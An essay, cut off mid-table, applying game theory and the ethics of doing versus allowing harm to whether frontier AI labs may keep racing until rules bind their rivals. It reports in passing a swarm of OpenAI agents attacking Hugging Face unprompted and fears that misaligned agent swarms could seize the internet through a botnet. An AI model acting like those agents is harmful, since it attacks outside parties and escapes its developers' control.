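# Doing versus allowing: may an AI lab that creates the danger wait for rules that bind its rivals?

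## The defence that a lab may race until rules bind everyone

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. During 2026 the leaders of several such companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and they asked for limits on the whole industry. Meanwhile their companies kept training and selling more capable models. In this report, the level-playing-field defence of this conduct is the claim that a lab may keep racing, without fault or with less fault, until rules bind its rivals too.

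The defence relies on an analogy with people who vote for higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra, or favour climate policy without voluntarily cutting their own emissions. We don't usually think they act badly. They are conditional cooperators, willing to do their part for a shared goal if enough others do too. The objection is that a lab creates the hazard that the rules would curb, whereas the taxpayer only withholds a contribution. How much that difference matters depends on the ethical distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

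### What the labs asked for in 2026

The public requests of 2026 varied widely in how tightly they would bind anyone. The most modest was a staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July. It had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. They wanted the option of slowing down later but, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, did not ask any company to slow down at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

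Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had signed it, and in September he asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's; labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself at once to the first step, whatever its rivals did. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination between companies would need government support.

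By the end of November he had an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles, and a summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) fills in what they would require:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models
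- embedded evaluators at every frontier lab
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

Amodei wanted any federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

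OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, 30 November, in a memo titled *People must remain in control of the future*. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) credits the memo to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and the company itself. Its two principles are that there should be evolving limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people, and that a developer should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a yardstick alongside other evaluations. They named no government body to enforce the standards, so they were less plainly asking for a law than Amodei was. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits of this kind eight days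 earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a collective agreement to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability.

The labs kept building throughout. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to the dates in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. Both labs also voluntarily delayed or paused some training. But both were open about their intention to carry on. Altman and Brockman called it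 "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

### Why one lab does not slow down alone

According to the staff letter, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That phrase covers several reasons for not slowing down alone, and they play different roles in a moral argument.

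One reason for a lab to wait is that slowing down alone could hurt it. Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards so that progress could continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". A second reason is that the sacrifice might achieve little. Nolan reports experts' view that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and Amodei said, in a passage that Lotz quotes, that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei also argued in September that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

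Labs also lack information about each other. OpenAI described making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards. Embedded evaluators would help, and Amodei valued them chiefly because they would let outsiders verify a promise to slow down. Finally, antitrust law may stand in the way of an agreement, though it doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own. Competitors who jointly limit their output can violate antitrust law, so OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to a *Wired* report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*.

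The level-playing-field defence is a reconstruction, since none of these people wrote that a lab may do whatever it likes until a law arrives. It covers the restraint that a lab says it would accept under common rules but does not yet practise alone. Some of their statements point the other way. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in its conduct, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety bars. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that it could build AI safely.

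It is a little unclear what that restraint amounts to. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's stated objections to a pause include the loss of AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, and the loss of benefits would still count against a pause that everyone joined. His essays suggest that he is a conditional cooperator on pacing, but it would be a mistake to assume that he would also stop if others did.

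### The defence in its strongest form

Suppose two companies, A and B, train the most capable models. Each company's director must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down ("restrain") or go as fast as she can ("race"). Director A cares about both revenue and avoiding a catastrophe. The table gives each outcome a single illustrative number for how good she judges it to be, taking both concerns into account.

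| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

She most prefers that both directors choose restraint, and least prefers to restrain alone, since she would lose her position and the race would go on without her. Let *p* be the probability, as she sees it, that B will choose restraint. The expected value to her is 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing, so restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. If she thinks the chances are even, she expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so she races. Director B has the same preferences and doubts, so she races too, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 she would have had if both had chosen restraint.

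Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which is a slightly different game from the one in the table. Changing the 3 in the table to a 5 would produce a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which director A would do better by racing even if she were certain that B would restrain. She would still have reason to vote for a rule, because a fine of more than 2 for racing would make restraint her better choice whatever B did, and with both labs restraining she would get 4 instead of the 2 she gets now. But she would no longer be willing to restrain merely because B did, so she would not be a conditional cooperator in the sense given above. The defence is stronger with the original numbers, because there director A lacks only assurance that B will restrain.

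Restraint here produces a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone in a group no matter who provides it. If A slows down and a catastrophe becomes less likely, B's staff are safer too. The catastrophe would be a public bad, a harm that spreads in the same way. Director A can argue that mutual restraint would be better for everyone than a race, but that her restraint alone would not bring it about, would badly hurt her company, and might leave the lead to someone less careful. She can add that she supports a rule binding both companies and will obey it when it comes, and that until then she does nothing wrong by keeping pace.

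A defender of the lab might also offer the level-playing-field defence as an excuse rather than a justification. She would then admit that racing was wrong and argue only that the lab deserves less blame for it. Evidence that competition puts a lab that holds back at a severe disadvantage may support this excuse but fall far short of showing that racing was right.

### The objection

The table's only players are the two directors. Everyone else a catastrophe would hurt counts only to the extent that the directors happen to care about them.

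David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made the best-known public statement of the objection the weekend that Amodei's September essay came out. He told the labs that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was "to agree not to build it", and that demanding their preferred regulations as a condition would look like blackmail. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, report this remark and a similar one from Senator John Cornyn, who said that developers were free to slow down their own product. Cornyn added that their competitors would not slow down, which is what director A fears.

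If "agree" means an agreement among the labs, Sacks's advice faces the antitrust problem. If it means that each lab should decline to build, he still has to answer director A about B. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei addresses why AI companies do not just act responsibly on their own, saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". That is a good reason to have rules, but it does not settle what a company may do before they exist.

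Sacks's remark also proves too much as it stands. One could tell the supporter of higher taxes that the easiest way to pay more is to pay more, and she would answer that she favours a rule for everyone and never claimed that her own payment would do the job. If that answer is good enough for her, the critic of the labs has to explain why it isn't good enough for them. The explanation runs like this:

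1. What excuses a conditional cooperator is that she withholds only a contribution to a shared burden.
2. A racing lab creates a risk of serious harm to other people.
3. The duty not to create such a risk does not lapse when others breach it.
4. So the level-playing-field defence does not carry over from the conditional cooperator to the lab.

The claim about contributions concerns positive duties, which are duties to help or contribute. Such a duty plausibly depends on what others do, because a fair share of a burden is hard to define when nobody else is carrying any of it. *When a duty may wait for others to comply* tests this idea. Climate is an awkward case for the critic because a person who drives a car adds to the hazard. *Where the tax and climate comparisons fail and where they hold* discusses this difficulty.

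The claim that a racing lab creates a risk does not specify whether the lab does, allows or enables harm. To do harm is to bring it about through one's own agency, as when I push you into deep water. To allow harm is to fail to prevent one that comes from elsewhere, as when I see you struggling and walk on. Enabling harm lies between the two. I remove an obstacle to the harm or supply the means for it, and someone or something else completes it, as when I leave open the gate through which a child reaches the pool. A lab trains models, sells access to them, publishes research and puts pressure on its rivals, and these activities may not all belong in the same category. *Doing, allowing and enabling harm* examines whether the distinction holds up, and *Which parts of a frontier lab's work count as doing harm* applies it to each activity.

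Most of the harm at issue has not happened, so the critic relies on risk imposition. To impose a risk is to expose other people to a chance of harm from one's act, whether or not the harm occurs. The labs' own people supply much of the evidence that the chance is serious. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post that Axios quotes. These are personal judgements rather than measurements, but a lab that cites such dangers in asking for rules can hardly reply that they are imaginary. It can still reply that its own models, carefully built, add little to them. *Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it* considers when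 a chance of harm wrongs those who bear it.

The third premise concerns negative duties, which are duties not to harm. If other drivers speed past a school, that doesn't give me permission to speed too. Lab leaders accept something close to this. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and Amodei held that AI companies should answer for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, a standard that applies whether or not rivals meet it. But they can still deny that keeping pace with the field is reckless.

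A lab may also reply with replaceability, the claim that an act makes little difference because someone else would do the same if the agent did not. Whether the reply succeeds depends on the baseline, the situation we compare an act with when we ask whether it made anyone worse off. When Amodei described the thinking behind Anthropic, his baseline was a world without the company, and the idea was that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk relative to that world by building carefully. In the same essay he conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which counts against the company in that comparison. *The reply that a rival would create the same danger* tests the third premise against this argument.

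The conclusion rules out one defence but leaves others. Director A might offer a lesser-evil justification, which holds that a harm is permissible because it prevents a much greater one, and say that her racing keeps a reckless rival from winning. Or she might concede that she acted wrongly and plead the pressure she was under. Both defences require evidence that her likeness to the taxpayer could not provide, and neither depends on that likeness. *How much competition can excuse* examines both, and *What the distinction decides and what it leaves open* discusses how much of the conclusion survives.

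## When a duty may wait for others to comply

We usually respect conditional cooperators because they don't ask for special treatment. Someone who will help pay for a shared road if her neighbours pay too would turn down the chance to free-ride by using the road at their expense. If nobody else pays, she keeps her money, and few of us would blame her.

### Giving and taking for the same payoffs

Economists study conditional cooperation with the linear public goods game. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave to students in Zurich, four players have 20 tokens each. A player may keep her tokens or put any number of them into a common project. A token she keeps is worth 1 to her. A token in the project is worth 0.4 to every player, including those who put in nothing. If player *i* contributes *gᵢ* tokens, her payoff is

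20 − *gᵢ* + 0.4(*g₁* + *g₂* + *g₃* + *g₄*).

A player loses 0.6 on each token she contributes, because she gets back only 0.4, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. A player who cares only about her own payoff will therefore contribute nothing, whatever she expects from the others. Yet all four do better if everyone contributes everything than if nobody contributes anything.

| | My payoff | Payoff of each other player |
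| --- | --- | --- |
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | 32 |
| I keep my tokens, the others contribute theirs | 44 | 24 |
| I contribute my tokens, the others keep theirs | 8 | 28 |
| All four keep 20 | 20 | 20 |

When the others contribute, a conditional cooperator contributes too and gets 32, although she could get 44 by keeping her tokens. When they don't, she keeps her tokens and gets 20 instead of the 8 she would get by contributing.

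The same game can be described as a public bad. Let *kᵢ* = 20 − *gᵢ* be the number of tokens that player *i* keeps. Substituting this into the formula gives her a payoff of

32 + 0.6*kᵢ* − 0.4 × (the number of tokens that the other three keep).

On this description everyone starts with 32. Each token a player keeps raises her payoff by 0.6 and lowers each other player's by 0.4, so keeping tokens looks like polluting a lake that all four use. But the numbers in the table are the same. If I keep all my tokens and the others contribute theirs, I get 32 + 12 = 44, and each of them drops from 32 to 24.

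So the difference between withholding a benefit and doing harm must depend on facts that the payoffs leave out, such as what each person had before anyone acted, whether they were entitled to it, and whether somebody's action took it away. Two people could agree about every number in the table and still disagree about whether I declined to give you 8 or took 8 from you.

### How people play these games

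Fischbacher and colleagues wanted to know how many people are conditional cooperators. Their 44 students played the game once, and each filled in a table with the amount she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of her group, from 0 to 20 tokens. The researchers then picked one member of each group at random and applied her table to what the other three had given, so any answer could cost real money. Half of the students (22) gave more when others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others' average up to about 10 tokens and gave less as it rose further, and the remaining three followed other patterns.

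Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave a bit less than the others, which the researchers call "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias". They suggest that this bias, together with the free riders, explains why contributions usually decline when people play the game repeatedly. If each person does slightly less than the others did last time, cooperation can collapse even in a group where half the members wanted it to continue.

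Two well-known experiments found that people held back less when their gains came at other people's expense than when they only failed to help others. In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1994, published in a journal in 1995), Andreoni had 80 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five that changed every round. Each student had 60 tokens per round. Half learned that each token they put in the group's account would earn every member half a cent. The other half learned that each token they kept for themselves would reduce every other member's earnings by half a cent, and they received a fixed sum each round that made the payoffs identical. Students who could help others contributed 34% of their tokens on average, and students who could avoid hurting others contributed 16%. In the last round, 42.5% of the first group and 90% of the second contributed nothing. Misunderstanding is unlikely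 to explain this, since only one student failed a test of the incentives afterwards. Andreoni concluded that people enjoy doing a good deed more than they enjoy not doing a bad one.

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, compared two versions of the game in the table above. In one, each player started with 20 tokens and could give them to a common pool. In the other, all 80 tokens started in the pool and each player could withdraw up to 20. Among 704 participants, 64% were conditional cooperators when they had to give, but only 42% when they had to refrain from taking. In groups that played a single round, the pool held an average of 32.6 tokens after giving and 23.8 after taking. Earlier studies had found conflicting results, and when Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments of typical size from their own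 data, cooperation was lower in the taking version in only 70% of them. The effect is probably real, but an experiment of typical size could easily miss it.

These studies show how people behave, which doesn't settle what they are morally permitted to do. Taking might still be worse than refusing to give, even if people find it easier. Earlier research that Gächter and colleagues cite is slightly more relevant because it concerns moral judgement. In it, people judged failing to contribute to a public good more harshly than exploiting an existing one, which counts against the view that the critic's distinction is obvious to everybody. But in all these games only the other players lose, and each of them has the same opportunity to take, whereas most of the people a frontier lab might endanger have no lab of their own.

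In a further experiment from the same work, members of a group could pay to fine each other. In groups that stayed together for 27 rounds, the average pool rose from 10.6 tokens to 43.1 in the taking version and from 16.9 to 44.1 in the giving version, so enforcement almost closed the gap between the two. This fits the labs' view that binding rules would change what they do, though the subjects were students in a laboratory, not AI companies. Gächter and colleagues also point out that a conditional cooperator who expects nothing from others contributes nothing, just as a free rider does. We therefore can't tell from a lab's racing whether it would stop if its rivals did. Its behaviour when it has little to lose from restraint, or after a rival has slowed down, would be better evidence.

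### Fairness and other people's slack

In the linear game, fairness is the only good reason to wait for the others. If I contribute all my tokens, I lose 12 and the other three players gain 24 between them, whatever they do with their own tokens, so my contribution is never useless. But if I contribute alone, I bear the whole burden and end up with 8, while each of them ends up with 28.

H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why other people's compliance matters in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), and John Rawls developed it into a duty of fair play. When people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they gain a right to similar restraint from those who benefit from their doing so. We owe this duty only to people who have already done their part. If none of my neighbours has paid for the road, I am not taking advantage of them when I don't pay either.

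The philosopher Liam Murphy asks what beneficence, the duty to help people in need, requires of us when others don't do their part. According to his "compliance condition", which *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes, a principle of beneficence should not demand more of me when I expect others to do less. I must still do what would be my fair share if everyone complied, but I can't be required to make up for those who don't.

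It is surprisingly hard to explain why requiring more would be wrong. Murphy denies that it would be unfair in the ordinary sense, because the requirement to take up slack applies to everyone equally. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, replies with the case of Jake, a prisoner who agrees to do a month of extra work for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden demands a second month of work before he will hand them over. Jake complains that this is unfair, and the warden could not answer him by saying that he treats every prisoner this way. Horton thinks fairness requires us to divide a burden among everyone who should carry it, not only among those who do.

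But Murphy's own view faces a serious objection from rescue cases. Horton describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. Either adult could save either child with only a small sacrifice. If both do their share, each saves one. If Jane saves one child and John walks away, Murphy's view implies that Jane has no duty to save the second, since that would be more than her share. Murphy accepts this conclusion, but most people find it very hard to believe. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) gives a good reason to reject it. Murphy thinks we should not have to suffer because of other people's moral failings, but neither should the person who needs help, and she would suffer far more.

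Horton thinks we can keep the fairness objection if we treat it as a matter of degree. The objection is weak when the extra help would only get Jane's clothes wet, and the child's life easily outweighs it. It gets stronger as the extra burden grows, and at some point it may be decisive even though the benefit to others is still large. Horton does not try to say where that point lies. The view seems right to me as an account of helping.

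Murphy's condition also offers a racing lab only limited support. If John walks away, the condition limits how much Jane must do, but she must still rescue one of the two children. Likewise, a lab that restrains itself while its rivals race is only doing its own share. The lab could answer that it loses more by doing its share when rivals don't do theirs, whereas John's refusal doesn't make the first rescue any harder for Jane. That reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on what the lab stands to lose.

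### Futility and self-protection

A lone contribution can also be futile. Suppose the project pays nothing unless it receives at least 60 tokens. If I put in my 20 and nobody else contributes, I lose them and help no one. But if two others have put in 40 between them, my 20 tokens meet the threshold. I then get 24 instead of 20, each of the other two contributors gets 24 instead of nothing, and the player who kept her tokens gets 44. So futility excuses me only when I have good reason to think that too few others will contribute.

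Self-protection is a different reason to wait, because others may harm me if I hold back and they don't. The best-known version of this argument is in chapter 15 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes's laws of nature are rules of reason for living in peace. They always oblige us to want everyone to follow them, but they oblige us to act on them only when we have enough security that others will do the same. A man who kept his promises where no one else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. The laws can't require that, because their purpose is to preserve people.

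*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety. One is low exposure, meaning that a company loses little if it cooperates and its rivals don't. The others are trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses from failing to cooperate, and little to gain from exploiting a rival's restraint.

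Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people act under this kind of pressure. They paired 338 online participants, who played companies developing a technology. Each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved her one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved her one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player who was ahead won a prize. The winner then risked losing everything she had earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

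The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The claim in the title comes from exploratory analysis, where the most robust finding was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Every pair raced under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have acted without a rival.

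Participants risked only their own winnings to keep up with an opponent, and this is the most important feature of the design for the moral question. The experiment did not test whether they would have risked someone else's winnings.

### Whether these reasons extend to duties not to harm

The original game could include a fifth person, who has no tokens and no choice to make. She starts with 32 and loses 0.4 for every token that the players keep. If three players keep all their tokens, she has 8 left, and she loses that too if the fourth player does the same. The fourth player gains 12 by keeping her tokens. She can fairly tell the other three players that they have no right to her restraint, since they have shown none, but she can't say this to the fifth person, who has broken no rule and gained nothing from anyone else's breach.

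Fairness therefore doesn't extend to harms of this kind. It governs claims among people who share a burden, and a bystander's claim not to be harmed doesn't depend on her carrying part of it. Rawls himself counted the duty not to injure others among the natural duties, which we owe to people whether or not we share any institution with them. Murphy (2000), in *Moral demands in nonideal theory*, also denies that fair shares apply here. "Deontology is individualistic", he writes, meaning that constraints such as the one against killing bind us individually rather than as a team. He sees no reason to spread the effects of other people's compliance with such a constraint fairly among everyone.

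Some duties not to harm depend on what others do. For example, driving on the left endangers people only where others drive on the right. A lab could argue that the right level of caution likewise depends on industry practice. But other drivers' conduct only determines which side is dangerous, and doesn't permit anyone to drive on that side.

The argument from futility is more likely to extend to harm. Suppose the fifth person loses all of her 32 as soon as the players keep more than 20 tokens between them. If three players keep 60, she has already lost everything, and the fourth player's restraint would not save her. *The reply that a rival would create the same danger* discusses whether the fourth player may then join in. But the argument applies only to harm that would happen anyway, and not every danger from AI is like that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and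 another company's decision to race would not have set those particular agents loose.

Hobbes is the hard case for the critic, because he makes even restraint from violence depend on assurance that others will show it too. In his state of nature, everyone has a right to do whatever they judge necessary to preserve themselves, and nobody has to give up that right until others will as well. Suppose two feuding neighbours each store gunpowder in the cellar, and a family who have threatened nobody live in the house between them. Each neighbour would get rid of his gunpowder if the other did, but fears an attack if he disarms first.

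Hobbes lets the neighbours wait because one-sided restraint would expose the man who showed it to the other. That reason doesn't cover risks to the family that add nothing to either man's defence. If one man could move his powder away from the shared wall and be just as safe from his enemy, his enemy's conduct gives him no reason to leave it there. Hobbes accepted a limit of this kind in a note to *De Cive* (1642), where he held that some laws of nature bind us even in war. His example was the ban on cruelty, because cruelty does nothing for anyone's preservation.

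If a neighbour really needs the powder and can't move it, Hobbes's theory does permit him to endanger the family. In chapter 28 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes even allows a state to harm innocent foreigners for its own benefit, provided it breaks no agreement. But this depends on his view that people outside a common government have no claim against one another's violence. A lab that asks for laws to protect the public can hardly rely on that premise. If the family do have a claim not to be blown up, the neighbour's fear of the other neighbour doesn't cancel it. He needs a separate argument from necessity or duress, of the kind that *How much competition can excuse* considers.

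The labs are also much safer than the neighbours. An American company that slows down may lose customers, staff and its lead, but courts and police protect it, and its rivals can't prey on it in Hobbes's sense. His argument fits relations between states better, since no government stands above them, and Amodei's fear of authoritarian powers fits it better than fear of a domestic competitor does. Even between states, the argument justifies racing only if racing makes the racer safer. If a catastrophe would kill the racers along with everyone else, self-preservation counts against racing too, unless holding back would leave the danger about as great.

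Hobbes's conditions are demanding even where his argument applies. He requires people to seek peace sincerely when there is hope of it, and to comply as soon as they safely can. A lab that followed him would have to adopt at once every precaution that does not seriously weaken it against its rivals. One example is Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators, which he made without waiting for other companies. The argument from assurance could justify delaying only the restraint that would leave a lab exposed, and the lab would have to show which restraint that is.

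## Doing, allowing and enabling harm

If a duty not to harm people binds us whatever others do, much depends on what counts as harming them. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey by the philosopher Fiona Woollard, begins with a rescue on a mountain. You are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third man, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the two men in your car will die. It seems you may drive on. Suppose instead that the boulder is blocking your road, and you can only get through in time by pushing it towards Charlie, whom somebody would otherwise rescue later. In both cases one man dies and two live, yet pushing the boulder seems wrong.

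The usual explanation is the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, other things being equal. For example, I may let a child drown if rescuing him would cost me my life (Blair 2015, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*), but I may not push a child into a pond to save my life. Because the doctrine is only comparative, killing in self-defence can still be permissible, and a parent who lets her child starve can still be doing something appalling.

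### What the distinction is not

We usually do harm by acting and allow it by failing to act, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives apparent exceptions. An actor who spoils a performance by not turning up seems to do harm without acting. A donor who phones her lawyer to cancel a payment to a starving child acts, but she seems only to let the child die. Some philosophers dispute these examples, and much of the disagreement about where to draw the line between doing and allowing comes from cases like the donor's.

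Whether someone does harm or allows it doesn't depend on intention either. A driver who hits and kills a pedestrian he never noticed does harm without intending it. A man who lets a child drown so that he can inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. The distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it belongs to a separate principle, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intended harm is harder to justify.

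People also seem to cause some of the harm they allow, so causation may not separate doing harm from allowing it. If your houseplants die because you didn't water them, your neglect looks like a cause of their death. On the simplest modern theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, and the plants would have lived if you had watered them. On some other theories, a cause must pass energy to its effect, so you didn't cause the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that we would then have to say people can be responsible for things they didn't cause.

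### Where philosophers draw the line

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate, looked at the sequence of events that leads to a harm. A person does harm if she starts the sequence, or if she sustains it when it would otherwise have stopped. She merely allows harm if she could stop the sequence and doesn't. She enables harm if she removes an obstacle that would have stopped the sequence, and Foot counted this as a way of allowing harm.

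Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who normally refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day the man rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. He has let his neighbour die, but it is odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left, so he doesn't seem to have allowed an existing threat to continue. Woollard replies that the timing is irrelevant, and that the sequence must instead be independent of the agent's conduct in the right way. But this independence can't be causal, since the neighbour would have lived if the man had stayed, and Foot never explained what other kind she needed.

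Quinn's own test is whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction. Driving past Charlie is an action, but it contributes to his death only by explaining why you didn't free him. Quinn made one addition, for a case in which you are on a train heading towards people you want to rescue and see someone tied to the track. If you don't stop the train because you want it to carry you on, Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, since the train is acting for you. If you have some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't mind if someone else did, you only let the person die.

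Jonathan Bennett complained that Quinn gives us no way to tell actions from inactions, since pushing the boulder could also be described as failing to leave it where it was. A possible solution is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if some feature of the agent had been absent. Shelly Kagan considered one such test, whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed, and gave a counterexample. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and starves after his elder brother, the new king, refuses him food. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne, so the test implies that the new king did the harm, when he obviously only allowed it. Kagan argued from a series of such cases that the distinction between doing and allowing could not withstand analysis.

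Bennett's test compares all the ways in which the agent could have moved, and counts her as doing the harm if most of them would have avoided it and as allowing it if most would have led to it. Pouring salt on a slug is doing harm, because nearly anything else you could have done would have left the slug alive. But Quinn imagined a case in which Henry is lying in a room where, unless he moves, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so on Bennett's test Henry does harm by lying still, though most of us would say that he lets Bill die.

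Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is more damaging. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to do it if Sassan hesitates. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have ended with Victor dead, so Bennett's test implies that he merely allowed the death, though he fired the bullet. Woollard traces the error to an assumption behind all such tests, that what an agent does must make the difference to whether the harm occurs. Sassan did harm to Victor even if Victor was going to die anyway. *The reply that a rival would create the same danger* takes up the separate question of whether Baxter's presence makes the shooting any less wrong.

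### Removing a barrier

Jeff McMahan showed that removing a barrier sometimes looks like doing harm and sometimes like allowing it. Suppose a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building. An enemy who takes the net away seems to kill the jumper, but a firefighter who moves his own net to catch two other people seems only to let the jumper die. McMahan concluded that people who remove a barrier do harm unless they provided it themselves and it either needs more from them to keep working or has not yet come into operation, in which case they merely allow harm.

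One could object that we are just reacting to the enemy's malice. Woollard removes the malice by supposing that a private citizen needs a net to save his wife from another fire. If he takes his own net, he refuses to let the jumper use it, which seems permissible. If he takes a net that belongs to the jumper, he deprives her of her own protection, which seems impermissible even though his motive is the same.

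Woollard's book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) makes ownership part of its analysis. An agent does harm if a fact about her conduct is part of the sequence leading to it, and allows harm if that fact is only a condition for the sequence. To be part of the sequence, the fact must be "substantial", and so must every fact that connects it with the harm. Facts about what is the case are substantial, but facts about what is not the case usually aren't, unless they go against what we normally take for granted, as the absence of oxygen from a room does.

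Suppose a driver is in a car on a slope above a cliff. If I push the car, my push leads to her death through the car's rolling and falling, so I do harm. If the car is already rolling and I don't put a rock in its way, I allow harm. If I remove a rock that would have stopped the car, my act leads to her death only through the rock's absence, so I still allow harm. But if the rock was hers and she had put it there for protection, its absence counts as substantial and I do harm.

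Blair objects to Woollard's appeal to what we take for granted. In a long war, bombs that use up the surrounding oxygen might become so common that nobody finds airless rooms surprising. On Woollard's view, someone who set one off would then merely allow people to suffocate. Blair thinks this can't be right, because whether I kill you shouldn't depend on how used everyone has become to killing. Blair also describes a push that starts a landslide, which sweeps away the rock that would have stopped the car. Woollard answers that the death would still depend on the push if someone else had moved the rock. Blair replies that an ordinary stabbing kills by stopping the flow of blood. If the blood had stopped flowing for some other reason, the death would not have depended on the stabbing, yet stabbing is a clear case of doing harm.

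The accounts agree about most ordinary cases but disagree about barriers. This table applies them to three of the examples:

| | I remove a rock that nobody owns | An enemy takes the firefighter's net | A man moves his own net to save his wife |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foot, as usually read | allowing | allowing | allowing |
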